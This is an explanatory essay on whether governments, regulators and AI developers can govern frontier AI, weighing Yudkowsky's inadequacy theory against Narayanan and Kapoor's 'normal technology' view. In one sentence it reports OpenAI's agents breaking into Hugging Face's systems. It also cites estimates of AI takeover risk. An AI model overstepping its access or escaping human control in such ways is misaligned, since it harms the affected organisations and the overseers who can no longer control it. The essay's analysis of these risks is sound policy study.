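# Can institutions govern advanced AI? The claim that there are no adults in the room

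## What the claim says and what adequacy means

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, public bodies, company rules and agreements between states. Its hardest questions concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models, and "developers" below means these companies. Critics of the present arrangements often complain that there are "no adults in the room". The phrase usually describes a meeting in which nobody is fit to take charge. Applied to AI, it means that no government, regulator or developer has the knowledge, authority and means to handle progress at its present speed.

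The press put the complaint more bluntly in 2026. Snow (2026) headlined an article for the business site Quartz *Nobody is governing AI*, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer made nearly the same charge in August in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026).

### Two readings of the phrase

The complaint combines two claims. The first is that nobody competent is paying attention. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes policymakers as "sleep-walking" because they regulate bias and deepfakes while companies race towards systems more capable than humans, and assume that the builders know what they are doing. A reply on the forum LessWrong goes further in response to *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). It argues that the companies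 openly say they will upend the balance of power, so a government that understood them would already have nationalised or banned the work. Since the government has done neither, the reply concludes that it "hasn't a clue".

The argument is weakest where it infers ignorance from inaction. A government is made up of many people, and an official may understand the companies' claims but disbelieve them, or believe them but lack the votes to act. The writer of the reply, for example, is fully aware of the claims and, according to the same comment, very sceptical of them. By late 2026, events had also made it hard to claim that officials were not paying attention. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had warned of a loss of human control. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI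 development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every field.

The other claim is that competent people exist, but no institution combines their knowledge with the authority and means to act on it. Paul Christiano, for example, headed safety at the US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety across OpenAI. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), speaking only for himself, argues that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it will count. On his account, some people are watching for the danger, but the means to slow down are missing.

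The developers' own behaviour fits this reading too. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an appeal for limits on work like their own. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since an earlier appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The US vice president, JD Vance, had found the September appeals "a bit of a Trojan horse". He may be right about the motive, but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that the companies, awkwardly, already control their own research schedules and release calendars. So the people with the knowledge are asking for action from people with authority who distrust the request. Bill Gates has written that "the world needs a plan" and that elected officials, among others, should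 help to make it. Kellerman, in *Looking for Leaders in the AI "Space"*, asks which elected officials.

The two readings call for different remedies. Briefings and public warnings can correct inattention, but they do little to help a minister who has read every briefing and has no power to stop a training run.

### How high a standard the phrase sets

In a November 2025 LessWrong post, *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, Rose Hadshar imagines that sane, competent and sensible adults are steering the transition to advanced AI, and asks what they would know. She means the adults children imagine, who stay level-headed even on very hard questions that nobody has faced before, rather than real grown-ups.

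Hadshar's first attempt at an answer has five parts. The adults would know which selection effects are likely to shape AI systems and humans. They would have a grounded sense of how other people will behave, such as whether the US government is likely to panic or China is likely to follow through on a threat. They would know which actions are hard to reverse, and would mostly avoid them. They would recognise when a leap of faith is needed, such as slowing down and trusting others to follow. And they would know which questions people can safely leave to AI systems and which people must answer for themselves. She says in a footnote that she hasn't yet thought through what the adults would actually do.

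This is useful as a prompt for thought but far too strict as a test of institutions. No aviation regulator or central bank has ever consisted of such people, yet air travel is mostly safe. If "no adults" means "nobody like that", the claim is true of every field and we learn nothing about AI from it. The list also covers only knowledge, and someone could know all five things without controlling any votes, budget or inspectors. A commenter under the post proposes a plainer rule, that people should not build something that could replace the human race until they are as sure as they can be that they are doing it right, but concedes that the world has already left that path. The argument needs a standard that a real institution, staffed by ordinary people, could either pass or fail.

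### The institutions in question

Legislatures and executives hold the most authority. They can forbid, license, tax and spend, and everyone within their borders has to comply. Regulators enforce the law against firms, using powers that a legislature delegates to them. Testing institutes are newer public bodies whose technical staff examine frontier models. They include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AISI can find a danger, but it cannot compel a developer to give it access.

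The developers have the models, the computers and most of the people who understand both. They also publish their own rules, called safety frameworks, on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. But no developer has authority over its rivals. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) nevertheless argued that companies were better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems and had the right incentives to do so. That view is hard to reconcile with Amodei's appeal of November 2026, in which he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

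Knowledge, authority and means have not always been scattered in this way. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, recalls that in the internet's first two decades the US Defense Department's research agency set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols and publicly funded universities laid the technical foundations. Private firms took part within a framework that the state had made. In those years the state more or less held all three powers together. With frontier AI, private firms lead the research and the state has to ask them what they have found.

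### Capacity in five steps

Institutional capacity is an institution's ability to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and correct its mistakes. This five-part division is a working tool for showing exactly where an institution fails, and it does not come from the literature.

In a food recall, for example, doctors in several towns report the same infection, and a laboratory finds that the cases are linked (notice). Investigators trace them to one batch of bagged salad (understand). An agency or the producer orders a recall (decide), and shops clear the bags from their shelves (carry out). Then somebody checks whether people have stopped falling ill, and widens the recall if they have not (correct).

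The whole response can fail if any one step fails. If the laboratories never compare results, the agency doesn't use its power to order a recall. If the investigators blame the wrong batch, the shops throw away good food and keep selling the bad salad. If nobody has the authority to order a recall, even excellent tracing leads only to a report. Because every step is needed, the chances of success multiply. An institution that gets each of the five steps right nine times in ten, with failures independent of one another, gets through the whole chain only about 59% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself five times), and one that always fails at any step never gets through. This calculation is a little too pessimistic about correction, which can repair an earlier mistake if the harm allows a second try.

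Inattention is a failure to notice or understand. The claim that nobody joins knowledge to power is about a later failure, either to turn understanding into a decision or to carry that decision out.

Whether an institution has enough capacity also depends on the problem it faces. *The AI Adoption Gap*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that if the US government falls behind in using AI, it may become unable to respond to the challenges AI creates. It could keep its current staff and budget and still have less capacity relative to those challenges. The paper also warns that hasty adoption could backfire, so buying more AI would not necessarily solve the problem.

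### What "adequate" means

An institution is adequate when it has enough capacity, soon enough, to keep a stated risk at or below a stated level. More precisely, the probability that harm *R* happens before date *T*, given what the institution does, must not exceed a tolerable level *L*. Unless *R*, *T* and *L* are all specified, neither the sentence "our institutions are adequate" nor its denial is true or false.

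The risk has to be specified first, because the same institution can be adequate for one harm and hopeless for another. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, points out that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies. These may well be enough for a defective product, because the injured person sues, the company pays and its competitors take note. Such laws deter harm mainly through the threat of liability afterwards. They offer much less protection against harms that leave no working courts or that nobody can undo, which is why irreversible actions feature so prominently on Hadshar's list.

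People most often talk past each other about what level is tolerable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) objects that people like Altman should not be the ones to strike that balance. But "some bad things" does not specify a level in the first place. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, while working on alignment at OpenAI, said the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept "might be as high as" 2%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, there would be about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they do not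 all refer to quite the same event. Still, anyone who accepts Aaronson's limit and Christiano's estimate must conclude that building at full speed would carry about 25 times the acceptable risk. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand can call the same institutions adequate without disputing any facts about how they work.

Adequacy also depends on the deadline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing research group on AI risk, argues in *The Problem* that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if it comes this decade. Suppose a government needs three years to get from a first warning to an enforced rule. It may be adequate for a danger five years away, but not for one two years away. The length of time also matters when judging a risk given as a percentage, since a risk of 1% a year compounds to nearly 10% over ten years.

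### Why timing is hard

Two older ideas explain why institutions might miss such deadlines. The first, the pacing problem, is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and bodies meant to govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues, who wrote about it in 2011, popularized the term; Lyria Bennett Moses had examined how law struggles to keep up with technology in 2007. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites both and describes legal institutions' inability to keep up as structural, which implies that the same legislators could not close the gap by working harder. *The Moral Check* (2026) draws the problem as an exponential curve of AI capability pulling away from a straight line of institutional oversight. The drawing illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how fast AI and lawmaking actually move, which has to be measured.

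The speed of a technology does not explain every delay in regulating it. Physicians identified black lung, the coal miner's disease, in the mid-19th century, but US federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times. For about a century, the federal government failed to act on a known harm, and a slower technology would not have changed that.

David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, described a different trap in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms, workers and customers have come to rely on the technology, and change, in Collingridge's words, "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

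A faster parliament would help with the pacing problem but would not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because legislating early means legislating in ignorance. AI makes the late half of the dilemma worse in at least one way, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model that the public has downloaded. The early half looks somewhat different, since the people building AI are themselves predicting grave harm. But informed people dispute those predictions, which makes them a poor substitute for the knowledge Collingridge had in mind, and a legislator who hears "coin flip" from one expert and "some bad things" from another still has to guess.

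Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. He favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in, which relies heavily on correction, the last of the five steps. Whether that is enough for AI depends on whether there is time to try again after the first serious mistake.

### Three positions

The "no adults" position is that no existing institution combines the knowledge, authority and means to keep AI's gravest risks tolerably low, and that none will in time. The adaptation position, which Khan shares, is that democratic governments have controlled powerful technologies before and can do it again, mostly with laws and agencies they already have. The late-but-forceful position is that governments will do little until a visible harm or the growing consequences of inaction leave them no choice, and will then act forcefully. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) similarly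 argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction grow too great, while Thornhill, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, fears that a disaster would provoke overreaction.

They disagree about how long institutions took to master earlier technologies, whether lawmaking can keep pace with this one, and whether governments have the staff, money and access to judge AI systems for themselves. They also disagree about whether developers can restrain themselves under competition, how everyone performed when AI systems caused incidents in 2026, and whether rival states can act together before a catastrophe forces them to.

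## The case that no capable institution is in charge

The most developed theory behind the "no adults" position comes from *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that predates the present AI race. He tries to explain why rich, educated societies leave plain problems unsolved for years, even when nobody wants the result. His cases come mainly from hospitals, universities and central banks. If he is right about those, it would be odd to expect institutions to handle AI better, since the technology is newer and the experts disagree more.

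### Three causes of collective failure

Yudkowsky traces these failures to three causes. First, decision-makers may gain little, or even lose, by doing what helps everyone else. Second, they may be unable to reliably learn what they need to know, even though someone else knows it. Third, a system may be broken in several places, so that no single actor can fix it, even though everyone would be better off if they all changed at once.

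Information can fail to reach the people who need it even if nobody hides it. Yudkowsky borrows an idea from economics called the lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Only the seller knows whether the car is sound. Honest sellers and cheats both say it is, so the buyer can't tell them apart and might offer only $8,000 for a car that would be worth $10,000 if sound. Some honest sellers then keep their cars, so a larger share of those still for sale are bad. Yudkowsky thinks public warnings have the same problem, because so many people demand attention for their causes that a sincere, well-founded alarm sounds much like the others.

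Yudkowsky uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium to describe systems that are broken in several places. In a Nash equilibrium, each party is already making its best move given what the others are doing. Sellers advertise on Craigslist because buyers look there, and buyers look there because sellers advertise there. Somebody could build a better site, but the first person to switch would find it empty. Yudkowsky calls such a situation inadequate when a better arrangement would also be stable if people could get to it.

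### The babies on soybean oil

The book's main medical example concerns newborns who cannot digest food and have to be fed through a vein. The standard American fluid took its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. Among babies whose livers were already damaged, according to figures Yudkowsky quotes, 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with four of the 42 who received fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could provide the fish-oil version.

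All three causes appear in Yudkowsky's account. A doctor who used an unapproved fluid risked losing their job, and a scientist who ran a large confirming study would earn little credit, because journals and hiring committees reward discoveries. Most people had never heard of the problem, and few of those who had could judge a dispute about how the body processes fats. Funding one large study would not have been enough, because doctors would still have had to learn of the result and regulators to approve the product. Yudkowsky insists that nobody involved wanted to harm babies.

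Scott Alexander's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* retells the case largely from a speech by Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did most to get the fluid, Omegaven, approved. In this account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was fairly helpful. In 2002 it took 48 hours to let her import Omegaven for a child with a soy allergy. It kept granting exceptions after a baby with liver disease recovered on Omegaven in 2004, and it paid for a small randomised trial. Funders, Gura's hospital and the manufacturer were less helpful. Gura and her colleagues wrote almost 20 grant proposals, and funders kept answering that everyone knew the fats were not to blame. Her hospital thought a larger trial would be unethical because some babies would have to go without the treatment. The manufacturer, Fresenius, did not apply for approval at first because the disease was rare, the product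 was cheap and applying was expensive. It applied in 2012, after a press campaign, and the FDA approved Omegaven in 2018.

So eight of the 14 years between the baby's recovery and the approval passed before the regulator had an application to consider. This takes some of the blame off the FDA, but I don't think it weakens Yudkowsky's theory. A helpful regulator and a determined pharmacist still needed 14 years, which is roughly what he would predict for a system broken in several places. In a later post, *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story*, Alexander adds that NBC reported on the unapproved treatment in 2013, so it had been on the news five years before the approval.

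The medical evidence for Omegaven is weaker than the book's tone suggests, and Alexander found no great large-scale study showing that it works better. The available evidence does favor it, though. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, a medical review, describes a study in which the condition reversed in 75% of infants on fish oil and 6% of those who stayed on soybean oil.

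### The same causes in AI

A legislator who votes to restrain AI immediately faces angry donors and perhaps lost jobs, and if the restraint works, voters never see the disaster it prevented. A developer's chief executive gains a great deal from releasing a better model. But the comparison with medicine is imperfect, because an AI that killed everyone would kill the executives too, whereas nobody on a journal's editorial board was going to be fed soybean oil.

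AI companies can have bad incentives even when their leaders take the risk of catastrophe seriously, because each company controls only a small part of that risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and one company could lower it to 19% by pausing while its rivals carried on. That company would give up its whole lead to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and the benefit would be spread across eight billion people. A selfish executive who believed the 20% estimate might still refuse to pause.

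Officials who cannot inspect an AI model are much like buyers in the used-car market. They have to rely on what the developer says about it, and they can't tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch. Vance's suspicion of a "Trojan horse" is what a sensible used-car buyer might feel. Officials could get more reliable information by examining the models themselves, or by looking for warnings that go against the speaker's own interests.

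Jacob Coxon's warning was financially costly. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. (The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at the lab at three years, but that includes his time at OpenAI.) He therefore had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value.

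His account of the two companies, given just after he quit, fits Yudkowsky's causes surprisingly well. In Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that reproduces his posts at length, he says that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the risks. He says people at Anthropic understand the risks well but think they had better build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. The situation he describes at Anthropic is a Nash equilibrium. He also says that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and admit their fears in private, so the public may not know how worried they are.

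Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. So his testimony is good evidence of how people inside the companies reason, but not of any particular breach.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), is harder to dismiss as a disappointed former employee because he stayed at the company. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably for keeping superintelligence under control. This is troubling because Anthropic is helping to create the problem. Lacking a plan for an unsolved scientific problem is not in itself a scandal, and cancer researchers, for example, have no plan that guarantees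 a cure.

How bad the equilibrium is depends on what a developer could gain by breaking an agreement to slow down. In a simple model, two developers each choose to race or slow down. If both race, each gets 2 points. If both slow down, each gets 4, and one that slows down alone gets nothing. If racing against a slow rival earns 3, the agreement holds once it has begun, because cheating would cut a developer's score from 4 to 3. Each developer then mainly needs assurance that the other will slow down too. But if racing against a slow rival earns 5, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and the agreement collapses unless somebody enforces it.

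These numbers are invented, but people disagree about which case describes the real situation. Amodei's insistence on a legal mandate makes most sense if cheating benefits the cheater. Coxon is optimistic about agreements between American companies but much less so about avoiding a global race. Yudkowsky's theory fits the first case better, because a good outcome is stable there but people fail to reach it. In the second case, good intentions would achieve very little, and stronger institutions would have to change the payoffs.

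### No alarm will ring

Yudkowsky's central claim in another 2017 essay is that there is no "fire alarm" for AGI. He was arguing against a hope that people who accept all this may still hold, that a clear enough sign of danger will make everyone act sensibly.

He starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10%. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Each was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

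When a fire alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but it doesn't create this common knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce many warning signs but nothing that works like an alarm. Every sign will be open to dispute, because each time a machine does something impressive, critics can say that the task was easier than people had thought. He predicts that no sign short of a working AGI will persuade everyone that it is time to act.

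Part of Yudkowsky's case is that even the people closest to an invention misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also describes a panel of AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years, and after a silence he got two tentative answers.

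The essay also contains a gloomier idea, which he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not suddenly become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of those passwords. An institution able to learn properly from the theft would probably have avoided the mistake in the first place. By this reasoning, an AI disaster would produce a response, but not a good one.

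Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about a good deal, but he accepted much of this in a 2022 post comparing their views. He wrote that even if people reached a consensus that powerful AI was dangerous, there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. He thought it wishful to answer a story of disaster by saying that "we" would never let it happen, because people can fail at quite basic challenges, especially new ones.

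Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar view from a more hawkish position. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that no elite team was coming to handle the arrival of superintelligence. This was a claim about the future, whereas Bremmer's judgement in August 2026 that almost nobody governs AI was about the present. Aschenbrenner wrote that children imagine heroic scientists and calm leaders will appear when things get serious, but he had concluded that a few people behind the scenes do most of the work. He still expected the US government to take over the project eventually.

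Despite its fatalistic reputation, MIRI's *The Problem* argues that people can still avert catastrophe through a sufficiently aggressive policy response, and MIRI wants an international treaty for that purpose. If governments are as incapable as Yudkowsky's theory implies, it seems strange to ask them for one of the most demanding agreements in history. I think the best answer is that halting AI development takes less skill than directing it. A government can forbid very large training runs without understanding what goes on inside a model, though both it and its rivals must be willing to do so.

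The events of 2026 only partly fit the fire-alarm argument. Disagreement has persisted, as Yudkowsky predicted, but the embarrassment central to his explanation seems to have faded. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. ETV Bharat reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. With a senator and the heads of two leading companies speaking out, it is hard to argue that people are keeping quiet for fear of looking silly. Coxon thought that warning shots, such as the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, had made agreements on pace between American companies more feasible.

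Yudkowsky's fire alarm also requires more agreement than politics does, since it has to convince everyone and a law needs only a majority. If governments still don't act, bad incentives and systems that are hard to change will explain it better than people's reluctance to react when no one else does.

### Where the argument is weak

Inadequacy is easy to find if one looks only for failures. A botched product recall gets more attention than a successful one, so memory is a poor guide to how often institutions fail. The book illustrates this problem. Yudkowsky's favourite example used to be infections from tubes that doctors place in patients' large veins, which killed 60,000 Americans a year although a five-item checklist could prevent half or more of the cases. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43%, so he switched to the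 example of the babies. A reader who sees only the new example gets a worse impression of hospitals than someone who knows both stories.

As the book acknowledges in a note, the infections probably fell partly because a federal health law had tied hospital payments to reducing them. The legislature had changed the incentives so that decision-makers gained from making the right choice.

Anaesthesia improved even more. Once anaesthetists tracked what happened to their patients and adopted monitoring standards, their patients' death rate fell to about a hundredth of its former level. Frequent lawsuits from patients helped. Yudkowsky notes that heart surgeons did not do the same. The two groups work in the same hospitals, often on the same patient, so inadequacy must vary with each group's incentives, and a general verdict on "institutions" leaves out most of what one would want to know. The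 improvement in anaesthesia is also hard to reconcile with the law of continued failure, because a profession that had tolerated avoidable deaths for decades learned to prevent them.

Pessimists can fairly answer that both repairs took years, and that patients kept dying in the meantime. Those deaths could be counted, and hospitals had thousands of chances to compare methods. An institution facing an AI that escapes human control might get no second chance, in which case even an excellent record of slow improvement would help little.

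The theory is also easy to stretch. Yudkowsky admits that he uses sleight of hand to fit some failures into his three categories. He counts human bias, for instance, as a problem of information because the person who spots it cannot persuade the decision-maker. He also warns against overusing the categories, saying that someone who sees the same picture everywhere might as well be blind. If three causes can explain every failure after the fact, we can't use them to predict which institution will fail next, or how badly.

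The book's opening case, in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is about whether an amateur could be confident that the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake. Yudkowsky thought so. He had decided from reading economics blogs that the bank was creating too little money and costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost output. A new governor began to create much more in 2013. Yudkowsky reported that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation.

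Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that Japan's real output had not been shrinking before 2013, apart from a fall during the global recession. Output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. The Bank of Japan also missed its 2% inflation target. Ui (2023), in *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations*, likewise concludes that the bank's attempt to reach the target by changing people's expectations failed between 2013 and 2022. Barnett's complaint was that one of the book's two main stories of an outsider beating the experts had not happened as told. He did not claim that creating more money had been wrong.

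Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably reply that if inflation never rose for long, the bank arguably never loosened policy enough, so nobody properly tested the advice. The three causes also don't depend on Japan, because people can gain from bad decisions whatever happened to Japanese output in 2013. Barnett himself said in the discussion below his post that he still broadly agreed with most of the book's main claims.

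I think the error does more to undermine the confidence of the "no adults" position than its logic. Yudkowsky's main example was meant to show how easily a well-read outsider can recognise an incompetent institution, but he misread the basic data. Critics of AI governance are usually outsiders too. They may be right that a regulator is failing, but they should check its record before saying so, rather than rely on a persuasive account of its incentives.

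### What would count against it

Anyone who claims that institutions can't govern advanced AI should say what would prove the claim wrong. The clearest counterexample would be a public body that used its own staff to find a serious danger in a frontier model, then ordered the developer to hold the model back, at real cost, before anyone was harmed. The same rule would have to bind the developer's rivals, so that none of them profited from the delay. This would show that officials can learn what they need to know, act on it despite pressure not to, and make several competitors comply at once.

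A voluntary pause is weaker evidence that anyone is in charge, because a company can end it whenever it has more to lose by waiting. But if several developers paused together and none resumed when that became profitable, pessimists would have to revise their view of the race between developers. Speeches, summits and signed statements should count for very little as evidence for either side.

One success would show only that such action is possible. To be adequate, institutions would have to manage it reliably and early enough to avert the risk. A forceful response after a disaster would refute the view that governments will do nothing. But Yudkowsky's law of continued failure predicts a bad response rather than none, so testing it means checking whether the new rules reduce the danger that prompted them.

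## The case that existing institutions adapt

Hospitals had the years they needed to learn how to prevent infections and anaesthetic deaths. People who hold the adaptation position think AI will also leave institutions enough time, because a new capability appears in a laboratory long before it changes the world. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

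### AI as a normal technology

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They present this as their median expectation and admit they could be wrong. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

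They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that warns doctors of an infection. Adoption is a hospital's decision to use the program, and diffusion is the spread of such decisions through society. Most news about AI progress concerns invention, which is the fastest stage.

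Products can fail even after the method works. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly came from flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. Mistakes like this make users cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

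Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can cause harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. But this took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely let the cars make millions of mistakes on public roads.

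Adoption is slow even where no lives are at stake. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, but in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the large effects to take decades.

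Most important for governance, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. If so, a medical regulator needs to keep up with hospitals rather than with every new model. Hospitals adopt new technology slowly, partly because the regulator makes them. That gives courts time to hear the first cases and legislators time to amend bad rules, so institutions get several attempts at all five steps of capacity, including correction. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

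Narayanan and Kapoor are also less worried than Yudkowsky about competition. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people bore the harm from accidents. Regulation made the companies pay for that harm, which ended this kind of competition. Among self-driving car companies, the safer ones have so far done better. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of the difference. But this is a sample of four companies, and when they wrote, the fourth, Tesla, had been aggressive without yet clearly suffering for it.

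The best counterexample, social media, comes from proponents of this view. Companies neglected safety in the programs that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to respond. A car crash can be traced to a time, a place and a manufacturer, but researchers still argue about how much harm social media does. Institutions should therefore adapt best to AI harms that people can easily trace to a product.

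Faster research alone would not refute this argument, because the later stages would still take time. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that research will suddenly speed up. An August 2026 essay on their list of essays, *At a glance*, argues from two case studies that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can't yet do open-ended AI research.

### Resilience instead of control

Much of AI policy is meant to control who can build or obtain powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They would rather governments invested in resilience, an idea they take from Marchant and Stevens, who defined it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm".

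A criminal who wants a persuasive email to trick an employee into giving up a password might make almost the same request as a marketing manager. The model has no way to tell which of them is typing, so it must either help both or refuse both and be useless for marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic biology and track access to dangerous materials.

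They object to nonproliferation for two main reasons. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. A world that relies on a few well-guarded models is also fragile, because one theft or technical breakthrough could defeat the scheme before anyone had built other defences.

They are unusually open about what happens if they are wrong. Some of their proposals should help in any future, including whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and a duty to report harmful events. But they cautiously favour the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that followed all their advice would be betting that they are right, although they want it to stay ready to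 change its policies.

Their most relevant essay of 2026 is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May. It responds to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Thompson agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers in hacking and biology justified extraordinary government action.

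They reply that an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restricts people who did not cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals hide. The government controlled exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because some people fear that AI could break into companies on its own, and nobody feared that about encryption software.

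The essay accepts some early action. It ranks voluntary testing of models before release among the milder extraordinary measures, and says that testing could give defenders time to prepare. It argues that stricter controls achieve little because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If control can delay a danger by only a few months, governments should use those months to strengthen hospitals, power grids and schools.

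Resilience, however, requires more of institutions than control does. An executive order can restrict a few companies, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such work, and that its record on resilience has been underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides want. So their case is that ordinary institutions could cope if they improved, which is a much weaker claim than that they will cope. In making it, they concede a large part of the "no adults" complaint.

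### Sleepwalk bias and the year-2000 problem

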